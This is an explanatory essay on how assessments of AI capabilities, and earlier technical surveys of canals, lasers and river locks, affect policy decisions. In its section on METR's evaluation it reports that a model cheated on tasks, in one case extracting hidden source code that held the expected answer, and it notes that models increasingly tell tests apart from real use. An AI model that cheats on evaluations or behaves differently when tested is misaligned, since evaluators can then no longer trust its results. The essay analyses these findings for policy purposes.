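# How technical assessments of AI capabilities and risks shape policy decisions

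## What are these assessments, and how can they affect a decision?

A technical assessment is a survey, test, evaluation or report of what a technology can do, what it will cost or what harm it may cause. Governments use these assessments when they must decide on something they cannot easily judge for themselves, such as the route of a railway or the release of a powerful AI model. Often those best placed to make the assessment stand to gain or lose from the decision, such as a firm that has surveyed the route of a railway it wants to build or tested a model it wants to sell.

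AI also develops faster than the evidence about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with guidance from over 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. In the meantime, officials have assessments of very mixed quality to go on. Whether an assessment deserves belief and whether it had any effect both matter, but they are separate questions, because a poor assessment can decide a vote and an accurate one can change nothing.

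### What evaluators test, and who they are

Most of the AI assessments that reach governments concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, from writing code to answering questions about chemistry. There is no fixed threshold for counting as a frontier model. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explained that it picks systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, with the computing power used in training as a rough guide. It acknowledged that this could miss other systems that pose risks.

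Three kinds of organization test AI models. Developers test their own and publish the results, with their safety reasoning, in a system card. Private outside evaluators test models that developers let them use. The one that comes up most is METR, a US nonprofit that measures how long a task a model can complete. The main government evaluators are UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Government evaluators don't necessarily have regulatory powers. In May 2026 CAISI, renamed CAISSI later that year, announced new agreements under which Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would give it models before release, and reported more than 40 evaluations to date. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

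These bodies measure either capability or propensity. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers push it, and a propensity evaluation tests what it tends to do without the push. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition of capability, under which a system can do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". This condition makes failures hard to interpret, because a model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out. Testers try to bring abilities out through elicitation, which includes better prompts, extra training on the kind of task in question, software tools, and ways around the safeguards. UK AISI uses all of these, but wrote that it still had a long way to go before it could claim to come close to the most that a well-motivated user could get from a model.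 Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if testers tune it on the same tasks that they then score. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability. A government therefore learns more from a model's success on a test than from its failure.

Propensities matter because two models with the same abilities can behave differently. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports measurements of four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to make claims about things one doesn't know. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these propensities led to predictable differences in task performance. Developers' practice lags behind this research. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers both capabilities and propensities, but it has several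 capability comparisons with other models and human experts and only one propensity test, on whether the model contradicts what it has learned. A model may also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

### One evaluation, taken apart

An assessment consists of a question, a method, a result, an interpretation and sometimes a recommendation. A choice about any of these can change the conclusion. The evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published in June is a good example because it includes alternative numbers alongside the one METR preferred.

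METR measured how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It reports this as a 50% time horizon, the time a human would need for tasks that the AI agent completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). It is not how long the agent can run. METR chose to measure capability rather than alignment, roughly whether a model's aims match its developer's, because METR thinks capability is the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same test software, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. This might well have been the lead finding if METR had set out to measure how the model tends to behave.

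The cheating forced a choice of method. METR had to decide what to do with a task that the model "solved" by breaking the rules, and the three options give these results from the same data:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
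| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

Eleven hours is about a day and a half of work, and 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The top of the interval in the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. That estimate is close to useless because discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks.

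METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, the company's published policy that ties levels of capability to required safeguards. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI, an interested party. This reasoning is defensible, but it means the conclusion that bears on policy rests mostly on evidence other than the measurement in the table. A reader who saw only a headline with "11.3 hours" in it would not know this.

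People also tend to exaggerate when they interpret results. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, describes companies that test a model on multiple-choice science questions and then announce that it can "reason" at graduate level. The guide advises asking exactly what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match.

METR's post contains no recommendation about whether OpenAI should release the model. Making one would also require a judgment about how much risk to accept. A cautious official could plan for 40 hours, the top of the standard interval, and a less cautious one for the central estimate of 11.3 hours, and both would be reading the post correctly. UK AISI's long-term aim is to define in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold, which would leave officials less room for interpretation. Bengio and colleagues make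 no specific policy recommendations.

### Independent in what respect?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and findings, and communicate what they find, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the testing resources. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests and continue their work over time. An assessor may meet this demanding standard in some respects but not others, so it helps to split independence into five questions.

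An auditor that relies on a developer's fees has a reason to please the developer, even if a rule bars fees tied to the verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that the auditor might still think future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. Many experts on frontier AI also hold shares in the companies, so individuals as well as firms can have a financial reason to favour a developer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats separating the payer from the evaluator as a distinct design problem, including how a fund would collect and distribute the money.

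The party that chooses the assessor can be different from the one that pays. For example, a neutral fund could pay an evaluator whom the developer had picked. Whoever chooses the evaluator can also drop it. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promote the work of independent evaluation firms, while their companies can limit those firms' access and do without their evaluations.

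Adan and colleagues distinguish between contributing content to an evaluation and setting its framework, meaning what counts as harm, which measures to use and how to analyse the results. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI safety institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its principal testing, and no document shows that Kenya ran a model. The Kenyan researchers are credited as co-authors of the report, but it is unknown whether they could have repeated the evaluation alone.

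What evaluators can check depends on the access a developer gives them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version described as "railfree", and the raw text of the model's step-by-step reasoning. This was a lot of access by the field's standards, but METR still could not check whether future models would learn to hide misbehaviour better, which it says requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the parties agree on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer cannot narrow them once the evaluators find something worrying.

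Evaluators may not have full control over what they publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, and that it understood the review to be about confidential information only. It also acknowledges that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR put the same note about review and approval at the top of its report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. CAISI, a government evaluator, doesn't sell AI models, but it has also faced limits on publication. In June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while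 they carried out an executive order.

Readers mostly cannot answer these questions from the assessments themselves. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025. Seventeen contained nothing on how the evaluators were chosen and paid, and 13 contained nothing on their access and resources. Some of the 20 were developers' own papers, where it is fairly obvious how the evaluators were chosen, but the reports by METR and UK AISI also scored zero on selection and payment. The scores measure disclosure, so a zero does not mean that anything improper happened.

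### What officials do with an assessment

For decades, social scientists have studied how policymakers use research. *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, by Alkin and King, traces three broad categories of use that came out of this work. In instrumental use, the findings change the decision. In conceptual use, they change how people see the problem. In symbolic use, officials cite the findings to justify a decision they have already made.

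Instrumental use is what most people have in mind when they call for evidence-based policy, but Carol Weiss, an American scholar of policy evaluation, thought it was rare. Her 1979 paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, sorted the ways research can affect policy into seven models. According to AcaWiki's summary, she thought a commissioned study could settle a decision only if several conditions were met together. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear and well supported, arrive while the decision makers are still considering the question, make sense to them, and not conflict with strong political interests. Weiss called the expectation that this would happen "wildly optimistic" and thought that studies with a direct effect mostly influenced narrow, low-level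 decisions.

Safety frameworks and legal thresholds look like attempts to create Weiss's conditions in advance, by specifying which test result matters and what action should follow. There is some evidence that this works inside companies. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is instrumental use, though of the narrow sort Weiss had in mind.

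Conceptual use corresponds to what Weiss called enlightenment. Ideas and generalisations from research gradually shape how informed people think, and years later a policy reflects them, though nobody can name the study they came from. Nothing checks these ideas for quality, and Weiss warned that wrong generalisations spread along with good ones and that sensational findings can crowd out important ones. A synthesis like that of Bengio and colleagues, whose stated aim is a shared understanding and which makes no recommendations, can hardly influence policy in any other way.

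Symbolic use covers several of Weiss's remaining models. When positions in a political fight have already hardened, each side uses research as ammunition. Agencies also commission research to deflect criticism, or associate themselves with well-known researchers for the prestige. The political scientist Christina Boswell centred her theory on symbolic use in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009). She wanted to explain why governments keep paying for research they routinely ignore, which the usual explanations for ignoring it (electoral pressure, busy officials, unreadable academics) do not account for. She argues that research has value to governments apart from its content. It can have a legitimizing function, where an organisation gains standing and a claim to resources because others see it drawing on expertise. It can also have a substantiating function, where it lends authority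 to a particular policy and undermines a rival's.

Boswell calls citing an assessment to support a decision already made "substantiating" use. Legitimizing use is broader, because a government could gain credit for having an AI testing institute whatever the institute found. Boswell also counts conceptual use as a form of instrumental use, because in both cases people value research for its influence on policy. That is fair as theory, but the effects of conceptual use are slower and harder to date, so it is worth treating separately when investigating what happened in a given case.

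Weiss observed that research is more likely to affect a decision when some of the people involved already support its conclusions. A minister who has already decided may use a report only to argue for that decision, but the report may still persuade an undecided cabinet. The use is then symbolic for the minister and instrumental for the cabinet, so anyone claiming that a report had influence needs to specify whose decision it influenced.

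### A test of influence

Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, suggests signs for telling the uses apart. When use is instrumental, decision makers take an intensive interest in the research and have no obvious wish to publicise it. When it is legitimizing, they have looser ties with the researchers but publicise the work widely. When it is substantiating, they choose topics and findings that suit them and publicise selectively. She expects substantiating use in contested fields where the opposing sides accept evidence as the way to settle a dispute. She tried the scheme on the European Commission's migration policy, which she chose because it favoured symbolic use, and called the exercise a "plausibility probe". The signs are therefore suggestive at best, and most require knowledge of what happens inside the organisation.

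Four plainer questions can often be put to the public record:

1. Did the decision makers have the assessment before they decided?
2. Did they cite it?
3. Did the decision differ from what they had planned?
4. Do other causes explain the decision equally well?

If the answer to the first question is no, the assessment did not influence that decision, unless officials were briefed privately before publication, which may happen months ahead. Whether officials cite an assessment is weak evidence of whether it influenced them. People who use research symbolically have every reason to cite it, and Boswell's signs suggest that people who use it to make up their minds may not. Citation is even weaker evidence for AI assessments, because officials may be unable to name a classified test.

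The third question matters most and is the hardest to answer, because it requires a record of the earlier plan, such as a draft order, an announced release date or a budget line. An assessment may also have mattered even if the plan did not change. For example, a model that passes its tests is released on schedule, but a failure might have stopped the release. In such cases, it helps to have evidence that the decision makers had committed beforehand to act on a bad result.

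The fourth question helps avoid crediting an assessment with a decision just because the decision came after it. In mid-2026 the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline. The answer to the first question is therefore probably yes, and the timing alone would suggest that the testing led to the controls. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, and judges that the evaluations had little effect. This is a journalist's interpretation of private events and could be wrong.

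The test misses most conceptual influence. If ten years of reports have changed what officials regard as a risk, the plan they started from already reflects that change, so the answer to the third question will show no difference.

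## How have promoters' surveys justified contested projects?

Old cases are easier to judge than recent ones because the projects have had time to succeed or fail and investigators have gone through some of the files. The three cases below concern a canal, a laser weapon and a set of river locks. In each, people who wanted the project to go ahead supplied a technical assessment, and an expert who knew the details objected early.

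### A canal through Panama

In the 1870s a private French syndicate sought a route for a canal between the Atlantic and the Pacific. One of its founders, Lucien Napoléon-Bonaparte Wyse, led survey expeditions in 1877 and 1878. On both trips he visited Bogotá to seek a concession from Colombia, which then governed Panama, and he got one in May 1878. Neither survey party reached the Atlantic coast, according to *1879 Paris Canal Congress*, but the syndicate still had plans for a sea-level canal with a tunnel of indefinite length. Its concession would have value only if the canal crossed Colombian territory.

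The US Navy had surveyed the region far more thoroughly. Rodrigues, who had covered the canal scheme for a New York newspaper, describes the Navy's work in *The Panama Canal*, a book hostile to the scheme that he published in 1885. In 1875 Commander Lull and the engineer Menocal studied a line close to the Panama railway. They judged a sea-level cut impracticable and estimated that a canal with 24 locks would cost nearly $100 million. Because the River Chagres floods, they planned to carry the canal over it on a 1,900-foot viaduct. American officers preferred Nicaragua, where the French syndicate had no concession.

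The syndicate recruited Ferdinand de Lesseps, famous for the Suez Canal, and in May 1879 a congress met in Paris to choose a route. Rodrigues called the congress "packed", and the voting record partly supports him. KHL's *The Panama Canal* reports 74 votes for a sea-level canal at Panama and 8 against, with 16 abstentions and 38 members absent. Only 19 of the 74 were engineers, and only one of those had been in Central America. None of the five delegates from the French Society of Engineers voted yes. Menocal, who had surveyed the line, abstained.

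Adolphe Godin de Lépinay, a chief engineer in the French government's department of bridges and highways, voted no and proposed a canal with locks. A ridge some 300 feet high crosses Panama, and locks could raise the canal by 80 to 100 feet and save a great deal of digging, as the Linda Hall Library explains. The congress paid the plan almost no attention, though he had warned the delegates publicly.

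De Lesseps became president of a new company, which acquired the concession and, according to Rodrigues, cut the cost estimates. The company also made a generous traffic forecast of 6 million tons of shipping a year, when Suez, with far more populous countries at either end, carried 8 million. The French economist Paul Leroy-Beaulieu thought 1.5 million was more likely at the proposed toll. By 1885 Rodrigues put the minimum total cost at £107 million, more than five times the American figure for a canal with locks. The company went into liquidation in 1889 with 800,000 French shareholders, and engineers sent by the receiver found that it had done no more than a fifth of the work, according to an account in the archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes. According to the Linda Hall Library, the sea-level plan doomed the French effort, though that may be a little too simple, since disease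 and the cost of borrowing also hurt it.

A successor company then tried to sell the remains to the United States. Congress had set up an Isthmian Canal Commission in 1899 to find the best route. Unlike Wyse's syndicate, the commission had no concession to sell. In November 1901 it recommended Nicaragua. *Isthmian Canal Commission Favors the Nicaraguan Route*, a newspaper summary, gives its figures. The last column, added here, recalculates the total with the French work priced at $40 million, the commission's estimate of its value.

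| Millions of dollars | Nicaragua | Panama at the French asking price | Panama at $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 189.9 | 144.2 | 144.2 |
| Payment to the French company | none | 109.1 | 40.0 |
| Total | 189.9 | 253.4 | 184.2 |

Panama was always the cheaper canal to build, and one commissioner, George Morison, filed a minority report in its favour. Newspaper readers could easily have missed this. The headlines of *Nicaragua Route Is the Best and Cheapest* (1901) gave the cost of the Panama route as $253 million and listed $109 million for the concession "in addition", although the $253 million already included it.

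The French company cut its price to $40 million. On 20 January 1902 the president sent Congress a supplemental report in which the commission unanimously recommended accepting the offer, as the Morning Oregonian's *All Favor Panama* (1902) reported. The lower price was enough to reverse the ranking without any change to the engineering estimates.

This looks like a good candidate for instrumental use, because the earlier plan is on record. In early January the House had voted almost unanimously for a Nicaraguan canal and rejected a Panama amendment by 170 votes to 102. In June Congress chose Panama, with Nicaragua as the fallback if the United States could not get a clear title (summarized in the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *Panama the route* (1902)). But the price cut and the report came so close together that it is hard to tell how much the report itself mattered. The Nation's *Panama Canal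 Politics* (1902), written before the supplemental report reached Congress, interpreted the House vote as a hint to the Senate to buy out the company.

The sellers also campaigned hard. Philippe Bunau-Varilla, once chief engineer of the French canal, published a comparison of the two routes based mainly on official American reports, and Scientific American's *Nicaragua or Panama* called it a valuable contribution. An interested party can make its case by choosing what to emphasise in a neutral survey, without producing its own.

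The Panama Canal opened in 1914. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) puts its cost overrun at between 70 and 200 percent, so official American estimates were not accurate either.

### The X-ray laser

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was President Reagan's programme to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. One candidate weapon was an X-ray laser that would be powered by a nuclear explosion. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California was developing it for the Department of Energy, so the officials who heard about its progress worked for the government that was paying for it.

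Edward Teller, the physicist who had founded the Livermore laboratory, wrote directly to senior officials about its X-ray laser. In December 1983 he told the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote to the arms control negotiator Paul Nitze and the national security adviser Robert McFarlane about a much brighter version called Super-Excalibur, a concept Livermore had not tested in a nuclear explosion. He suggested to Nitze that a single module the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force, if the missiles came into its field of view.

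Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the programme, drafted letters to Keyworth and Nitze to correct what Teller had told them. In the first, to Keyworth, he wrote that the agreement was only qualitative and that many physics questions remained open. In the second, he wrote that at current funding the laboratory could not reach even the lesser goal, Excalibur, before the end of the century. He thought a weapon like the one in Teller's letter was "Not impossible, but very unlikely." The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send the letters, and he didn't.

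GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, records Batzel's reasons for not sending Woodruff's corrections. He saw no need to send one to Keyworth, who was a physicist and knew Teller as a "technical optimist". He objected to the letter to Nitze because it discussed budgets outside the normal process, and told Woodruff to make his case in person. Neither reason is absurd, but as a result Teller's written claims went to Washington without written corrections from Woodruff.

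Woodruff resigned from the post in 1985. In October 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987) made public his charge that Teller and a colleague, Lowell Wood, had given policymakers "overly optimistic, technically incorrect" information. But GAO found that three weeks after Teller's first letter, Woodruff himself had sent Keyworth a memorandum describing two of the three measurements as in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. The laboratory's official presentations, some of which Woodruff attended, had also given similar dates for reaching Excalibur. Woodruff went through Teller's letter with Nitze in a two-hour meeting. But he never got to put his view to McFarlane, or to the director of the CIA, whom Wood briefed in April 1985 using test results that Livermore later found to be incorrect.

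GAO's comparison was weak because it took the laboratory's official statements as its standard without checking them, and it did not try to determine who was right. Even if Teller's claims resembled the official ones, both could have been too optimistic. Representative Pete Stark called the review inaccurate, misleading and biased and asked for a retraction, which GAO refused (The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989)). The Department of Energy's own investigators were the president of another weapons laboratory and a former director of Livermore. They agreed that Teller and Wood had been optimistic. The officials who had received the claims told one of the investigators that they did not feel misled, but they were not the best judges of that if they had believed the claims.

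The American Physical Society, the main professional body of US physicists, published an outside study of directed-energy weapons in 1987. Its study group concluded that, even in the best circumstances, an informed decision about such weapons would require a decade or more of intensive research. The study covered lasers and particle beams generally and did not specifically assess Teller's letters. Its influence is difficult to trace. The Scientist reported that SDI's managers later settled on a ground-based laser with a tenth of the power they had originally planned, and less than a hundredth of the level the Society had calculated. That choice is consistent with lowered ambitions, but The Scientist does not attribute it to the study.

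No particular decision is on record as having followed from Teller's letters either, and officials said they treated the letters like other experts' advocacy of "visionary" technology. In February 1986 Batzel told a House committee that no data supported the letters' claim about the desk-sized module, though he later added that no data refuted it. Woodruff's successor told GAO in 1988 that the laser was still not ready for engineering, and the United States never deployed one.

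### Locks on the Upper Mississippi

The US Army Corps of Engineers studies whether waterways need new infrastructure and also builds it. In the 1990s it was studying whether to spend about $1 billion lengthening locks on the upper Mississippi and Illinois rivers. Many of the locks were too short for a modern string of barges, so crews had to split the string and take it through in two parts. Whether the time saved by longer locks would be worth the cost depended on how much cargo, mostly grain, would travel by barge over the following decades.

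Donald Sweeney, the economist who was the study's technical manager, built a model called ESSENCE to estimate this. It allowed for farmers selling their grain to nearby processing plants if shipping by river became slow or expensive. A model without this option overstates future barge traffic and therefore the benefit of longer locks. Sweeney's results in 1998 showed that longer locks would not be worth building for several decades, if ever, according to *Army Corps Exaggerates Demand For Longer Mississippi River Locks*, a release by an environmental campaign group that opposed the project. He refused orders to change the model's inputs to produce a favourable recommendation, and the Corps removed him from the study's management (Service to America Medals' *Donald Sweeney*).

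In February 2000 Sweeney took his complaint to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles disclosures by federal employees. He told GovExec in *Army Corps whistleblower says he has no regrets* (2001) that commanders had directly ordered analysts to reach a predetermined conclusion. In November 2000 the Army's inspector general substantiated the allegation that officials had manipulated data to justify the project's cost. The inspector general also found signs that the Corps had an inherent preference for large construction, as a senator noted at a later Senate hearing. Two generals and a colonel faced discipline, according to PEER, the group that had helped Sweeney file his disclosure.

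The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the study separately and reported in February 2001. It called ESSENCE "a major advance" over the Corps' earlier economic models, but wanted the Corps to consider cheaper ways of managing traffic at the locks before extending them. The study needed both the Council's review of its economics and the inspector general's investigation of officials' conduct, because the forecasts could have been wrong even if the officials had acted properly.

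In November 2002 Quaid reported in *Corps clamps down on whistle-blower* that Sweeney had been honoured for his role in stalling the project, and repeated Sweeney's charge that top officials had doctored the $54 million study behind it. An award citation credits Sweeney with saving the country up to $1.5 billion, but this was premature, because Congress authorised longer locks at seven sites on the two rivers in 2007. His disclosure delayed the decision and made the Corps redo its analysis, but it did not end the project.

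Sweeney got further than Woodruff, perhaps partly because the claim he disputed was easier to check. He could point to particular inputs in a model, and an investigator could look at who had changed them and why. Much of the argument at Livermore was over whether a result was in "quantitative" or "qualitative" agreement with predictions, and GAO found that the scientists had not agreed on a numerical threshold between the two. The details were also secret.

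### Are such cases typical?

People remember these cases because something went wrong or somebody complained, so the cases don't show how often promoters' assessments mislead. They also can't isolate the effect of who paid for an assessment, because that requires controlled comparisons.

The best-known evidence on frequency comes from transport. Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries, completed between 1927 and 1998 and together worth about $90 billion. For each project, they compared the construction cost estimated at the time of the decision to build with the actual cost, after removing inflation. They argue for using that estimate because later ones, however accurate, cannot have informed the decision.

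| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62 |
| Road | 167 | 20% | 30 |
| All | 258 | 28% | 39 |

Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of projects. The sample was not random, because the researchers used only the projects for which they could get sound data, 258 of the 343 they found. They think this makes their figures too low, because managers with embarrassing overruns have reason to withhold their accounts.

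The paper, subtitled *Error or Lie?*, concludes that lying best explains the low estimates. Honest mistakes should produce estimates that are too high as well as too low, but these are overwhelmingly too low. Forecasters should also learn from their mistakes, yet the overruns show no significant change over 70 years. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reject optimism as an explanation for the same reason, since a whole profession would have had to keep deceiving itself for decades. The remaining explanation is the incentive to underestimate, since a low estimate helps a project win approval and the penalty for being wrong is small.

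Flyvbjerg and colleagues also rely on interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs, in which American planners, engineers and economists admitted that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. These interviews are the paper's most direct evidence of deception, but they come from a small number of transit projects, and Wachs called most of his evidence circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that they have not finally proved that lying is the main cause, although their abstract is much less cautious.

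The first step of the argument contains a mistake. Suppose two tunnels would each cost $100 million. One team of honest engineers estimates $80 million for the first, and another team estimates $120 million for the second, so the average estimate is right. The government builds the one that looks cheaper and ends up with a 25 percent overrun. This happens without any dishonesty or average optimism, because the government used the estimates to choose and nobody finds out what the rejected tunnel would have cost.

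Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, prove this in general. Let X be a project's true payoff and Y the forecast, and suppose forecasts are right on average, so that E(Y − X) = 0. If a higher forecast makes a project more likely to go ahead, even when other factors also influence the decision, then the expected error among selected projects, E(Y − X | selected), is greater than zero. Requiring a higher forecast payoff for approval increases this average error, because a project then needs a more favourable error to pass, but the approved projects are still better on average than they would be under a lower requirement.

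To see whether the selection effect is large enough to matter, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 projects shortlisted for Sweden's transport plan, treated the official costs and benefits as true, and added random errors. They then selected the 100 projects that looked best. Errors with a standard deviation of 30 percent produced overruns of about 15 percent, and errors of 50 percent produced overruns of about 30 percent, close to the average that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found. Nobody knows how large the real errors are, because measuring them would require final costs for projects that were never built. The simulation therefore shows only that selection could explain the overruns. Eliasson and Fosgerau say they refute the argument for deception but leave open whether deception occurred.

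The second step, about learning, is somewhat stronger. If forecasting methods had improved over 70 years, the errors should have shrunk, and with them the overruns due to selection. But the test by year of decision had data for only 111 projects, so finding no trend is weak evidence that there was none.

Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, points out that Flyvbjerg's later papers make optimism the main cause of overruns, and argues that there is little conclusive evidence for this either. Cost estimates for projects in Sweden's national plans rose by almost 60 percent on average between entering the plans and being ready to build. A minority of projects accounted for most of that increase, and estimates for half of them rose by 20 percent or less. In a partly overlapping set of 276 finished projects, the final cost was only 4 percent above the estimate at the official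 go-ahead.

Whether Sweden has a serious overrun problem or hardly any depends on when one thinks the decision was made. Eliasson thinks it was made early, because the government can cancel a project at several points but rarely does once the project is in the plan. He also argues that outside beneficiaries of a project have an incentive to understate costs, but that the Swedish Transport Administration has no particular incentive to do so, since its budget doesn't depend on individual estimates. Eliasson works for the Transport Administration as well as for a university, so his argument about incentives deserves some caution. The 60 percent figure is easier to trust because it doesn't flatter his employer.

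Overruns alone are poor evidence that anyone lied. An order to change a model's inputs, or an admission in an interview, is much better evidence, but researchers have such evidence for only a few projects.

### How a weak assessment gets through

Whatever the motive, the range of options in these projects was often too narrow before the technical work was complete. Wyse's syndicate could profit only from a Colombian route, and the Corps leaned towards construction when better scheduling might have helped. Eliasson finds a milder version of this problem in ordinary planning, where officials describe an investment as "needed" and then ask only how to build it, without comparing it with other uses of the money.

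Favourable assumptions are harder to spot, because each can be defended. When the company behind the Channel Tunnel sold shares in 1987, its prospectus described 10 percent as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that the estimate was a best case, which investors could easily mistake for an average. The World Bank calls this kind of assumption the "EGAP-principle", for "everything goes according to plan". Livermore's dates for Excalibur similarly assumed budgets that never arrived. Even Teller's claim about how soon Super-Excalibur might work began "Assuming even moderate support, together with considerable luck". An official repeating the claim to a colleague could easily leave out those conditions.

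Institutions also tried to keep disagreement internal. Energy Secretary John Herrington visited Livermore and told reporters he favoured freedom of expression within the laboratory, but warned weapons scientists not to air their disputes publicly (Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*). In 2002, two years after the Army had confirmed Sweeney's allegations, a Corps lawyer argued that his comments on his own case would be "disruptive" and grounds for discipline. Openness alone is not enough, though, since Godin de Lépinay objected in front of the whole Paris congress and still lost. Sweeney's objection had more effect because it reached an agency that could prompt an investigation.

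Outside review also tends to come after people have committed themselves. The French syndicate had its concession a year before the congress met, and the Research Council reported on the locks after the Corps had spent years and some $50 million on its study. Eliasson regards such early commitment as the root of the overrun problem. It leads governments to build the wrong projects, and it lets local landowners and municipalities whose cooperation is necessary demand expensive extras. Adding a standard percentage to every estimate would correct the budget on average but leave the ranking of similar projects unchanged. Norway has tried reviewing projects earlier by introducing external quality assurance of initial cost estimates, and research that Eliasson cites found that this radically reduced overruns.

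## What happened when governments had AI research assessed?

In the 1960s and 1970s, public funders in the United States and Britain asked outsiders whether AI research deserved their money. An American committee reported on machine translation in 1966, and the mathematician James Lighthill completed a report on AI for a British research council in 1972. Funding fell after each report, and many later writers blame the reports. The American committee was partly dealing with hopes that promoters of machine translation had raised by staging a press demonstration in 1954.

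### The 1954 demonstration

On 7 January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown's language institute, had gone to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic. He left convinced that the field needed a practical experiment, and took the idea to his friend Thomas Watson, the founder of IBM. IBM was only beginning to develop computers for non-military uses, so both partners would benefit if the experiment succeeded.

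The system had a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings, and six rules. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) explains how it worked. Each dictionary entry carried number codes that determined which rule the program applied. For example, the Russian for "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*, so the words have to swap places in English. When the program reached the code on *mayor*, it looked back for a matching code on *gyeneral* and, if it found one, reversed the two words. Other rules chose between two English meanings, such as "angle" or "coal" for the stem *ugl-*, depending on the ending that followed. No entry had more than two English equivalents, and the program did not analyse grammar.

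According to IBM, the demonstration included more than sixty sentences. Most were about chemistry and followed a few fixed patterns, such as "They produce alcohol out of potatoes." With a larger dictionary, the rules could have handled more sentences of the same form. The sentences on general topics, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech," worked only because the developers had written dictionary entries and codes just for them. The developers also avoided questions, negatives and sentences with more than one clause. Hutchins points out in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that reporters mostly quoted the general sentences, three of which IBM had highlighted in its press release.

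The newspapers reported how small the experiment was. Plumb's front-page New York Times article, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (1954), gave the size of the vocabulary but added that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the words or languages the machine could handle. Dostert forecast that machine translation in important fields might be achieved in "five, perhaps three, years". Few reports explained how the system worked, so most readers could not have known how closely the developers had fitted it to the sentences it translated. That fitting mattered more than the system's size, because a small system that worked on unfamiliar text would have been much better evidence for Dostert's forecast.

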